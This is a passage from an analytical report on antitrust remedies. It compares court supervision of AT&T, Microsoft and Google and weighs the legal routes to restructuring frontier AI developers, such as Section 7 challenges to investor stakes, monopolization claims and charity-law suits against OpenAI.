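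The Commission focused on the conflict of interest created by Google's ownership of the tools for buyers and sellers as well as the marketplace between them. New rules would leave that conflict in place, so a sale is a natural solution. Brinkema focused instead on the tie and the conduct that accompanied it, which rules could plausibly stop.

The Commission investigates a company, decides whether it broke the law and chooses the remedy, subject to review by the EU's courts, while the Justice Department must persuade a judge at each stage. The Commission can therefore threaten a breakup more easily, but a threat is little evidence of whether the practical problems would be smaller in Europe.

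### Critics and defenders of the rulings

The Open Markets Institute campaigns against monopolies and filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases. Sandeep Vaheesan, who works there, argues that the two judges let Google keep the means it had used to break the law. He relies on the Supreme Court's support for divestiture in *du Pont*, and adds that Apple, Samsung and Verizon could manage without Google's payments.

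His objection to the payments is stronger than his objection to letting Google keep Chrome. Google secured its exclusive contracts with payments, and if it can keep paying, it can use monopoly profits to outbid smaller rivals. The search violation did not depend on owning Chrome in the same way. *Du Pont* was a merger case, so it does not establish a general preference for breakups.

Barry Lynn, who directs the same institute, attributes the outcome to "cowardice" by both judges in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026). He sympathizes with their position, since each had to decide alone what to do with one of the largest companies in history. Lynn also credits the lawsuits with discouraging Google from making other acquisitions. The judges may well have been afraid of causing damage, but the Microsoft precedent, which called for caution, is enough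 to explain their written reasons.

Other observers find the results unsurprising. Forrester analyst Nikhil Lai, cited by TechSpot, said that courts are generally reluctant to break up large companies and often prefer measures that could give rivals a better chance. According to AdExchanger, some advertising companies thought a forced sale would have led to years of litigation. During the remedy trial, Brinkema pointed out that small publishers use DFP for free and could suffer if a sale disrupted it. The chief executive of PubMatic, which competes with AdX, thought the conduct rules would open both sides of the market for the first time in about 15 years. Because rivals have an interest in such rules, their willingness to accept less than a breakup is more notable.

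The most useful criticism came from Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton. He told Hendrix that enforcers had concentrated on proving liability and paid too little attention to remedies. They did not bring in enough engineers to answer Google's claim that separation was nearly impossible, so the judge had no equally detailed alternative. Kshirsagar also asked why separation should take so long if Google's AI was as good at rewriting software as the company advertised. Lynn agreed that the Justice Department had failed to explain how easy a separation could be.

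The limited code review makes this a convincing explanation for part of Brinkema's decision. But better engineering evidence would not have changed her view of tying law or the economist's concession that good conduct rules might be enough. In the search case, Mehta could have accepted that Chrome was easy to separate and still refused to order its sale because the evidence of causation was weak. Coding tools might shorten the work, but a separated system also needs testing, contracts and customers who are willing to move.

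### Which reasons would apply to an AI developer

The causation test would make it hard to break up an AI developer that grew by training its own models. Suppose OpenAI had used illegal exclusive contracts to keep rival chatbots off phones. It would argue that people chose ChatGPT because it appeared early and worked well, much as Google pointed to the quality of its search engine. Plaintiffs would have to separate the effects of the contracts from those of the product, and explain why the remedy should divide OpenAI's research or computing operations when its contracts had caused the harm.

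The speed of change would matter even more in a case against an AI developer than it did in Google's. Mehta described generative AI as "highly competitive", citing the many new companies, their access to capital and their constant competition on quality. He did so even though OpenAI had calculated its own share of American chatbot use at about 85% in December 2024. A different developer could be leading by the time a case reached judgment, just as the social media market changed before the ruling on Meta.

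Engineering evidence would be at least as important and harder to obtain, because a company's own staff would know best which models, data and computing systems its products shared. Plaintiffs would need independent engineers with enough access, and more than fifteen hours with the code, to test claims that a division was impossible.

The reasoning about ties is easier for plaintiffs to avoid. It would apply if a company forced customers of one product to take its AI model as well, but not if the government challenged an acquisition or an investment, where *du Pont* would support a forced sale. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the investment was likely to harm competition. The government never had to prove this for Google's AI stakes because it withdrew its request that Google sell them.

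The lack of a buyer would also matter less in some cases. If a court ordered Google to sell its Anthropic shares, Google could sell them to many investors on the stock market without moving any code. A court could also create an independent company by having the parent distribute the new company's shares to the parent's existing shareholders, as in the Standard Oil case. Neither method would help much if the new company still depended on its former parent for chips, data centers or model weights.

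Google's argument that AI would soon disrupt the market worked because AI came partly from outside the businesses at issue. An AI developer could not use this argument in quite the same way, since AI would be the market in question. The developer would have to show that other AI developers, or some newer technology, threatened its position. Strong evidence of such competition could help it avoid a finding of monopoly, before a judge considered how to divide the company.

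## How courts supervise a restructured company

Both Google judges chose conduct rules over a breakup, so someone now has to check that Google follows them. A breakup reduces this work but rarely ends it. Standard Oil's successor companies needed little supervision after 1911, because each could run on its own and the decree mostly barred them from recombining. AT&T's regional companies needed supervision for 12 years after their separation, because their decree kept them out of several markets they wanted to enter.

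The work of supervision depends on what the decree still requires after the breakup. A ban on merging again is easy to enforce, since a merger is hard to hide. A temporary supply contract between the two halves may cause disputes, but it expires. A line-of-business restriction is harder to enforce, because someone must decide whether each product falls inside the forbidden market. Orders to hand over assets such as data or technical documents are harder still, because someone must test whether they work. Page (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, notes that the Justice Department, in its 2008 report on monopoly law, preferred plain prohibitions and used Microsoft's duty to license its technology as an example of a challenging alternative.

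A structural remedy may include some of these duties, while a conduct remedy consists entirely of them and leaves the company with a reason to evade them.

In the AT&T case, the judge and the Justice Department supervised the restructuring themselves. Later judges added technical committees. The most detailed rules are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) against Google.

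| | AT&T | Microsoft | Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Justice Department | Three-person technical committee, Justice Department, states | Five-person technical committee, Justice Department, states |
| What they may see | Company records, staff | Records, staff, source code | Records, staff, systems, source code, algorithms |
| Route to the judge | Company asks the department, then the judge | Committee reports to the plaintiffs, who may go to the judge | The same, but Google may also object to the judge |
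| Duration | 1982–1996 | 2002–2011 | 2026–2032, unless the judge changes it |

### Judge Greene and the AT&T waivers

A regional company needed a waiver from Judge Greene to enter long-distance service, equipment manufacturing or information services (such as electronic news and databases). From 1984, Greene made the companies take their requests to the Justice Department first. The department reviewed them and gave him its view, and competitors could object.

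Even modest plans could require permission. Mobile phone networks, for example, often crossed the boundaries of the calling areas, and the decree treated a connection across a boundary as long-distance service. Greene also had to interpret the restrictions. In 1987 he ruled that the ban on "manufacturing" covered designing and developing equipment as well as making it.

Rubin and Dezhbakhsh (1995), in *Costs of delay and rent-seeking under the modification of final judgment*, report that most requests eventually succeeded. They find that the delays cost much more than any reasonable estimate of what the reviews were worth, even assuming that every decision was correct. Because that assumption favors the review process, it strengthens their conclusion. Lobbying and uncertainty added further costs. But reviews can also deter companies from filing harmful requests, and this benefit is very hard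 to measure.

The longest dispute concerned the restriction on information services. The Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the decree's restrictions were still necessary, and in February 1987 it recommended lifting this one. Greene refused that September, though he soon allowed the companies to transmit information that others had produced. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit told him to reconsider under a more lenient test, because no party to the decree opposed the change. Newspaper publishers, who were not parties, opposed it because they feared competition from the telephone companies. Greene finally lifted the restriction in July 1991, but made clear that he thought this was a mistake.

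It took almost four and a half years to remove a restriction that neither the government nor AT&T was defending. The question was unusually contested, so it is a poor guide to ordinary waivers, but it illustrates how a judge who must approve every exception can become an industry's regulator.

Without a waiver clause, the companies might have faced an even harder test. Goldfarb's *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* describes the traditional rule for a defendant that wants to change an antitrust consent decree. In 1932 the Supreme Court required "nothing less than a clear showing of grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions. It later added that a court should not loosen a decree that has not fully achieved its purposes. These rules keep a company from easily escaping a settlement it regrets, but they also make outdated restrictions hard to remove.

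Congress took over in 1996 with the Telecommunications Act. A regional company that wanted to sell long-distance service to its local customers now had to apply to the FCC state by state and show that it had opened its local network to competitors. The FCC had 90 days to rule on each application, after consulting the Justice Department. It rejected several before approving the first, for New York, in December 1999. The deadline made each ruling prompt, but the first approval still came almost four years after the Act because the companies had to meet the conditions first.

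### Microsoft's technical committee

Microsoft's committee was meant to give enforcers the technical knowledge that Greene had lacked. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and its staff. The Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Microsoft Corporation Settlement Information* identifies the members in 2005 as Harry Saal, Franklin Fite and Edward Stritter. They could inspect source code, but the plaintiffs could not use the committee's findings in court. If a dispute had reached the judge, the plaintiffs would have had to prove the problem with other evidence.

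Most of the trouble came from the decree's requirement that Microsoft license its communications protocols, the rules Windows computers use to exchange messages with Microsoft's server software. The licenses were meant to let competitors' servers work with Windows too, but they were of little use without accurate documentation, which Microsoft struggled to produce.

The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to build working software from them and reported every gap or error they found. By February 2006 they had identified 71 problems serious enough that Microsoft had to fix each within 60 days. The committee reviewed Microsoft's first 58 fixes and found that only five completely solved the problem. The Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006) calls these results disappointing. After Microsoft assigned more senior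 engineers, about 66% of 37 later fixes appeared to succeed.

Even so, both sides concluded that correcting the documents one error at a time would not work. Microsoft put a senior vice president, Robert Muglia, in charge of rewriting large parts of them and gave licensees a full credit against their royalties in the meantime. It also agreed to extend the licensing provision by two years, to November 2009.

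The rest of the decree was due to end earlier, and several states asked the court to extend all of it to November 2012. Kollar-Kotelly (2008), in *New York v. Microsoft Corp*, extended the remaining provisions only to November 2009. The judge blamed "extreme and unforeseen delay", since competitors still lacked complete, accurate and usable documents more than five years after the judgment. The extension was not a punishment, as nobody had ever asked the court to find that Microsoft had violated the decree. The two sides had instead settled each problem by negotiation as it arose.

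New products meanwhile created more work. RCPmag's *Feds Slog Through Windows 7 Documentation* (2009) reports that Microsoft delivered 30 new technical documents and 87 updated ones in one month while developing Windows 7. The committee's engineers responded by focusing on reading the documents directly, which they considered the most efficient way to find errors.

A further agreement extended the decree to May 2011. That January, the Department of Justice (2011) was still reporting on a schedule for resolving known documentation problems before the decree expired. Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, call the licensing provision by far the most difficult and expensive part of the judgments to carry out.

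The committee was good at finding faults, but only Microsoft could correct them. The benefit to competition is less clear. Kollar-Kotelly admitted in 2008 that the court could not know what effect the documents would have once they were finished. The delay is more discouraging because Microsoft was cooperating by then and the inspectors had the expertise and access they needed.

### Google's technical committee

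Mehta gave Google's committee more power than Microsoft's had. Its members may question employees, copy documents, and study and run Google's source code and algorithms. They report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that, and must alert them immediately to a suspected violation. When a competitor complains, the committee investigates, meets with Google's compliance officer and proposes a solution. If that fails, the plaintiffs can ask Mehta to enforce the order and, unlike in the Microsoft case, may use the committee's reports as evidence.

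The committee also recommends the security standards that Google's competitors must meet before they receive search data, and it audits those that receive it. The order excludes any competitor that poses a risk to national security.

Mehta signed the order on December 5, 2025, and appointed the committee's first three members on January 21, 2026. PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026) identifies them as Tammy Savage, the Justice Department's choice and the chair; Gerry Campbell, the choice of the Colorado-led states; and John Abowd, Google's choice. The plaintiffs wanted the members to work full time for salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives. Google, which pays for the committee, wanted them to work part time for pay closer to an expert witness's. It also proposed one-year terms on the theory that most of the work would come in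 the first year, though Microsoft's experience suggests that it won't.

The three members could not start until March 30, after signing agreements on their services, confidentiality and legal protection. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes their first five weeks of work. They formed a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, bought an internet domain and searched for two more members. They also asked Google for an interview with an employee who knew its security standards, but a month later Google had not named one. Mehta eventually approved Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive, as the last two members, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

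In May the sides were still negotiating the agreement that would let the committee see source code. The plaintiffs expected competitors to receive data no earlier than late fall 2026 or early winter 2027, more than two years after Mehta found Google liable. Mehta had planned for some of this delay by allowing one of the order's six years for setup. The ban on exclusive contracts needed no setup and took effect on February 3.

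### Disputes over the supervisors

Much of the argument since then has been about the committee. On May 1, the sides asked Mehta to decide how much Google may see of the confidential information that competitors give the committee. Google wanted its lawyers to receive everything the committee had considered in making a recommendation. The plaintiffs proposed to show the lawyers only what the committee had relied on for the important points.

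Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia largely agreed with the plaintiffs on May 29. He feared that competitors would stop talking to the committee if Google automatically saw what they said. The most sensitive documents are the business plans that competitors must submit to qualify for the data. Google may ask for access to a plan if it believes in good faith that it needs it to assess the committee's recommendation, and the judge will settle any objection.

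This ruling took only four weeks. At a hearing in June, Mehta predicted that later disputes could be resolved "very quickly", according to May (2026) in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. But in October, Google complained that the Justice Department and the states were trying to impose unreasonable measures that went beyond what Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Some conflict of this kind is almost inevitable because the 2025 order left the plaintiffs and the committee to write the license terms, privacy safeguards and certification rules later, and each new detail gives the two sides another chance to fight over the remedy.

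The advertising case has reached the same stage. Brinkema's ruling requires Google to appoint an antitrust monitor (Hale, 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*). In early October, the two sides' draft judgment contained competing terms for what the monitor may do and what data it may see. The Justice Department wanted Google to open its exchange to rivals within six months, while Google wanted 12 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months, or longer if local law required it.

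Some disputes still reach the judge even when an expert committee is in place. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, won an injunction that requires Google to let competing app stores onto Android phones. A technical committee in that case accepted Google's plan to list those stores on a page separate from ordinary search results. MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026) reports that the companies then asked the judge to consider a dispute over whether the committee's reasons contradicted the trial record.

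The government's staff can also change. Barry Lynn, the breakup advocate, told Hendrix that the handover to the Trump administration's antitrust team had weakened the government's case for breaking up Google. The search order will still be in force after the next presidential election, so at least one more handover is likely.

### The argument over administrability

Judges often cite the practical burden of running a remedy, which lawyers call its administrability, as a reason to avoid breakups. Crandall argues in a 2001 review that structural remedies rarely helped competition, and in later work he counts AT&T's waiver requests among their drawbacks. If the benefits of a breakup are doubtful, even a moderate burden of supervision is hard to justify.

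Rory Van Loo's *In Defense of Breakups* (2020) argues that courts and scholars exaggerate the burden of administering a breakup. Large companies often sell or spin off parts of themselves voluntarily, with help from specialized bankers and consultants, and a court could use the same specialists. Van Loo also thinks judges underestimate the work that conduct remedies require. John Kwoka and Tommaso Valletti's *Unscrambling the Eggs* (2021) similarly argues that even mergers completed long ago can often be undone.

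Voluntary separations are good evidence that the technical work is possible, but weaker evidence of how quickly a court could get it done against a company's wishes. Managers choose which business to spin off and when, and they can cancel the plan if it proves too difficult. A company fighting a court order has no reason to do the same work quickly.

Van Loo's point about conduct remedies is stronger. The court supervised Microsoft for more than eight years even though the company was never divided. Google's committee spent months on contracts and hiring before it could begin its main tasks. A fair comparison between conduct remedies and breakups should include the time this supervision takes.

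The AT&T waivers are awkward evidence for both sides because they came from conduct rules that accompanied a breakup. Greene could not simply have omitted those rules, because a regional company that sold long-distance service would have had the same reason to obstruct MCI that AT&T once had. A breakup therefore needs little supervision only if the division itself removes the conflict of interest. The court has to keep supervising if each successor company could profit by re-creating that conflict.

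### Court time and model releases

Suppose a court separates a frontier AI developer from its data centers and bars the new model company from building its own. Two years later, the company cannot rent enough compute for its next model, so it asks the court to waive the ban. A slow ruling matters more if the company releases several models while it waits.

Anthropic released an Opus model about every three months in 2025, with Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. The table applies that pace, as a rough measure, to some of the intervals in these cases.

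| Procedure | Time taken | Releases at one every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on Google's access to competitors' information | 4 weeks | 0 or 1 |
| FCC's deadline for a long-distance application | 90 days | 1 |
| Time Mehta allowed to set up Google's committee | 1 year | 4 |
| Lifting AT&T's information-services restriction | Almost 4½ years | About 18 |
| Microsoft's decree, from judgment to expiry | 8½ years | 34 |

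The count of 18 comes from the most contested AT&T restriction, so it is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Even a routine request that took one year would span four releases, or six if the developer released a model every two months. Some of those releases would be small updates, and a waiver about data centers might matter only to the largest. But while it waited, the company would have to plan its next big model without knowing whether it could build the facilities to train it.

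Rapid technical change can also make it unclear what an order covers. The Google judgment covers generative AI products if one of their main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics. That description fits a chatbot well, but the parties could argue at length about whether it includes a product that mainly carries out tasks, such as writing software or running experiments. The AT&T breakup led to similar arguments about the word "manufacturing", even though telephone equipment changed far more slowly than AI.

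A court could reduce these delays by writing deadlines into the decree. A restriction could expire after two years unless the plaintiffs showed it was still necessary, and a waiver could take effect automatically if nobody objected within 30 days. But an overworked committee might miss a harmful request. Automatic approval would be safest for changes the court could easily reverse, such as a short-term lease of computing capacity, and least suitable for a merger or a transfer of model weights.

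### Who could supervise an AI developer

Mehta's order calls for a committee of experts in fields such as AI, search technology, software, economics, human behavior and data protection. A committee for an AI developer would need a different mix of expertise. At least one member should have trained large models, because a judge will need to know whether two companies can really share a training system or a set of weights. The committee would also need people who can test models, run data centers and protect weights from theft, as well as an economist to judge the effects on competition.

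Few people are qualified to serve on an oversight committee, and conflict-of-interest rules exclude some of them. Under the Google order, committee members and their staff may not have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before joining, unless Judge Mehta approves. They also may not work for one until a year after they leave. In August the two sides proposed a list of companies covered by the second rule. The Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI, among others.

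An AI researcher who joined the committee would therefore give up the chance to work at almost every leading developer for a year afterward. The restriction is sensible because the committee sees Google's code and its competitors' plans, but it supports the plaintiffs' argument for high salaries. A court supervising an AI developer might have to pay members for the year they cannot work in the industry, or rely more on academics and retired engineers, whose practical knowledge might be less current.

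Access would require more care than it does at Google. Anyone who copied a frontier model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a committee that kept its own copy would give thieves another target. Its members should examine the weights on the developer's premises and take away only their findings, much as OpenAI's outside assessors are to do. The court should settle these terms before the committee is appointed. Google's committee had worked for a month without an agreement on source code, and one on weights would probably be harder to negotiate.

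Most of this work would not require a security clearance, because model weights and training methods are usually trade secrets rather than government secrets. But a developer may build systems for intelligence or military agencies, or test its models with classified information about weapons. Members who supervised those parts of the business would need clearances at the level of the material, possibly Top Secret. The judge could not simply order a clearance, because the executive branch grants them and would also have to agree that each member needed to see the particular information.

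This would give the government some control over who could do the supervising, in a case where it might also be the plaintiff and a major customer of the company. A reasonable compromise would be for two of the five members to get security clearances before the decree took effect. The other three could start on unclassified work immediately, and the committee would not have to stop whenever a question involved a classified contract.

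## Legal grounds for restructuring an AI developer

A court could restructure an AI developer only after someone won a case against the developer or one of its owners. The claim most likely to lead to a structural remedy today is a challenge to a large investor's stake under Section 7 of the Clayton Act. It would probably end in a sale of shares and leave the developer intact. A monopolization case could break up the developer, but the plaintiff would have to prove much more. State officials can also sue under charity, consumer-protection and nuisance law, and California has already done so.

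### Monopolization: defining the market

A plaintiff suing under Section 2 of the Sherman Act usually has to define a market and show that the developer has monopoly power in it. Economists often test a proposed market by asking whether raising all prices in it by about 5% would be profitable. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to products outside the market, the proposed market is too narrow.

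In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. These figures are still a useful rough guide.

OpenAI looks most like a monopolist in consumer chatbots. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI put OpenAI's share at 80% when they sued OpenAI and Apple in August 2025, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's own figure from late 2024 was similar, at 85%. But both figures are old for a fast-moving industry, and OpenAI would argue that the relevant market is broader.

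In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online edition, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat all general-purpose models as one market, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They write that open-weight developers consistently match the best models about six months later.

Whether a six-month-old model can substitute for the newest one depends on the customer. It may be good enough for translating product manuals, but a company looking for security flaws may need the best model available. A plaintiff could therefore propose a market limited to the most capable models. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model in the past few years, so none of them would clearly have a monopoly in that market either. The plaintiff's best chance is probably the consumer market, where habit and default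 settings matter more than small differences in quality.

### Whether AI tends toward monopoly

Some scholars think competition among developers will not last. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model costs far more than using it to answer a question. Suppose training costs $1 billion, each answer costs one cent, and customers want 100 billion answers. One company could supply them for two cents each. If two companies split the market equally, each would have to pay for training, and the cost per answer would rise to three cents.

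They also expect popular products to keep improving faster than others. More users generate more data, which the developer can use to train a better model and attract still more users.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. They estimate that OpenAI could spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running its models to earn more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, splitting the same customers between two companies would raise total costs from $6 billion to $7 billion, or about 17%. Customers might easily gain more than that from competition.

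Companies behind the frontier can also catch up cheaply. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. Each further improvement at the frontier takes a much larger increase in compute, so a company can come close to the best model for far less money. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million.

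Goldstein and Salib argue that user data has mattered less since developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and learning from the results. Progress now depends more on how well engineers design those tasks.

The best evidence for Goldstein and Salib's view is that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google had the money, the computing systems and the key invention behind today's language models in 2017. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker because the $5 million figure leaves out earlier research, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, and the model still trailed OpenAI's best at the time. Users might also stay with a company for reasons that their argument about training data doesn't cover. For example, a chatbot that remembers years of someone's conversations is hard to leave, even if a rival's model is just as good.

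The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* takes the opposite view, arguing that the large technology companies increasingly dominate AI through high entry barriers and anticompetitive practices. It recommends using Section 7 against harmful partnerships, breaking up monopolies and regulating cloud computing as a public utility.

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* favors structural separation, which would stop one company from owning several stages of the supply chain. For example, cloud companies might be barred from the AI model market, and chip designers might be barred from investing in AI developers.

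The two sides are partly discussing different markets. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, which they concede excludes arguments about companies that operate at several levels. Developers could compete fiercely on models while all depending on the same few suppliers.

A judge could not order the kind of separation AI Now proposes just because the industry was concentrated. The plaintiff would need to prove that a particular company broke antitrust law, and an industry-wide rule would probably need new legislation. Goldstein and Salib would advise against antimonopoly regulation even if some market power emerged, because the hope of temporary monopoly profits encourages companies to innovate.

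### Conduct that could exclude rivals

A plaintiff would also have to prove improper conduct. The most plausible claims against an AI developer involve exclusive deals for distribution or compute. A developer might also force customers to take its model to get another product they need. Plaintiffs have already brought claims over both kinds of exclusive deal, mostly in suits by Musk or his companies.

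X and xAI are suing over Apple's use of ChatGPT in iPhone software, which they say is exclusive. CTV News reported that Judge Mark Pittman in Texas refused to dismiss the case in November 2025 but stressed that he was not judging its merits. He had scheduled it for a group of trials starting October 19, 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025).

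That September, X and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now known, permanently dropped their claims against Apple on undisclosed terms. Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that the claims against OpenAI continued and that OpenAI wanted to see the agreement. OpenAI will probably question how harmful its contract with Apple was, given that Musk's companies were able to settle their complaint about it with Apple.

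Musk also brought antitrust claims in California over OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft. The judge put them on hold while a separate dispute over OpenAI's charitable mission went to trial (Law360, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). An order in July 2026 could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, but Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubt the claims will get far, pointing to the judge's skepticism.

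In a third case, ChatGPT users said Microsoft had weakened OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim, but Microsoft failed to force the case into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

A plaintiff can also sue over an attempt to monopolize, which does not require an existing monopoly. The plaintiff must prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. This claim would suit a case against a fast-growing developer, but several strong rivals would make a dangerous probability of success difficult to prove.

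A plaintiff who won any of these cases would probably get a ban on the offending contract, because the causation test from the Microsoft case requires stronger evidence for a breakup. The developers could also face Section 1 claims if they agreed to slow down together, and they have sought an antitrust exemption to do so, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

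### Investments and partnerships under Section 7

Section 7 of the Clayton Act is an easier route because the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone has a monopoly, and because a forced sale is the normal remedy for an illegal acquisition.

The obvious targets are Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib point out that the large technology companies do not own or control these developers outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. But Section 7 does not require control, and du Pont had to sell its stake in General Motors even though it held only 23%.

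In the du Pont case, the government sued about 30 years after du Pont bought most of its shares in General Motors. The Supreme Court allowed the challenge in 1957, ruling that courts could judge the threat to competition as of the time of the suit. An investment that looked harmless when an AI developer was small could therefore become illegal as the developer grew.

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their three partnerships. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had received rights to share in the developers' revenue or profits, along with some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had also committed to spending much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

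The staff identified three ways these deals could harm competition. They could make it harder for other developers to get compute and talent, make it more expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic to change cloud providers, and give the investors confidential technical and business information that competitors lacked. The staff did not decide whether any partnership was illegal, so the report gives a plaintiff theories to investigate rather than proof.

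A plaintiff could also argue that owning part of a rival makes a company compete less aggressively. Suppose Google raised the price of its Gemini models and lost $100 million in profit as customers left, with $30 million of that profit going to Anthropic. Google would recover only about $4 million through its 13.4% stake in Anthropic. This effect alone looks too small to justify a forced sale. The theories about compute and confidential information are stronger, because a cloud company could gain from the conduct they describe without owning much of the developer.

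Amazon and Google would have two good defenses. First, Section 7 exempts shares that a company buys "solely for investment" and does not use to reduce competition. Their Anthropic shares generally carry no votes, which supports this defense, but a plaintiff could argue that their cloud contracts still give them influence. Second, Anthropic buys cloud services from several companies, so no single investor has shut the others out of that business.

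Regulators have been cautious about these deals. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority declined to open a full merger investigation into any of the three partnerships. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. That reasoning depends on British law, under which the test is whether a company has gained influence or control, and would not prevent a Section 7 suit.

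Ordering a technology giant to sell its stake in an AI developer might do little to make the developer more independent. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026) suggests that the real antitrust question is whether frontier developers will become independent competitors or keep depending on the technology giants. Anthropic would still need Amazon's and Google's data centers even if both companies sold their shares. A court that wanted to reduce this dependence would also have to change the supply contracts.

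A full merger would be easier to challenge than a minority stake. If one leading developer tried to buy another, a plaintiff could point to the direct loss of competition between them, and a court could stop the purchase before the companies combined their staff and models.

### Charity law and *Musk v. OpenAI*

OpenAI could also be sued under charity law because it began as a nonprofit and a nonprofit foundation still controls it. A charity's managers may not use money donated for a stated purpose for anything else. If they do, a court can order them to return the assets or restore the charity's control.

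Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. He said its leaders had abandoned its mission of benefiting humanity and turned it into a profit-making company. He demanded $134 billion, according to The Decoder (2026), and wanted the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring. He also sued Microsoft, arguing that its $10 billion investment in 2023 had helped OpenAI's leaders break their promise.

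The deciding question at trial was whether Musk had sued in time. A claim for breach of a charitable trust must be filed within three years, as the Daily Journal explained. OpenAI argued that the deadline had passed because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and OpenAI's for-profit business dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits.

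On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously agreed with OpenAI. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, as DW reported. The claims against Microsoft failed on the same ground. The judge had split the case into liability and remedy phases, so the trial ended before she had to consider restructuring OpenAI.

The American Bazaar concluded that OpenAI no longer faced the threat of restructuring. This may be premature, since Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. But Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit expired was a question of fact (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence.

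The jurors answered only the questions about time limits, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also does not prevent a state attorney general from suing. Attorneys general are the main enforcers of charity law, and California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a claim.

### The attorneys general's 2025 terms

California and Delaware used this authority in 2025, when OpenAI needed both states to accept its reorganization. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes an 18-month investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta obtained commitments that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and remain in California.

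Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set similar terms, which preserved the Foundation's control of the company's board and its safety committee's authority over releases. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also tell Delaware in advance about significant governance changes.

These terms affect who controls OpenAI, but they do not break it up. They also make a new case under charity law harder to bring, because both states accepted the structure they would be challenging. If OpenAI broke the terms, however, either state could argue that its acceptance of the reorganization depended on them. A judge might then strengthen the Foundation's control, replace directors or return assets to the charity. No other leading developer is controlled by a charity, so only OpenAI could be restructured this way.

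### California's 2026 suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the Foundation in San Francisco over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, not charity law. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

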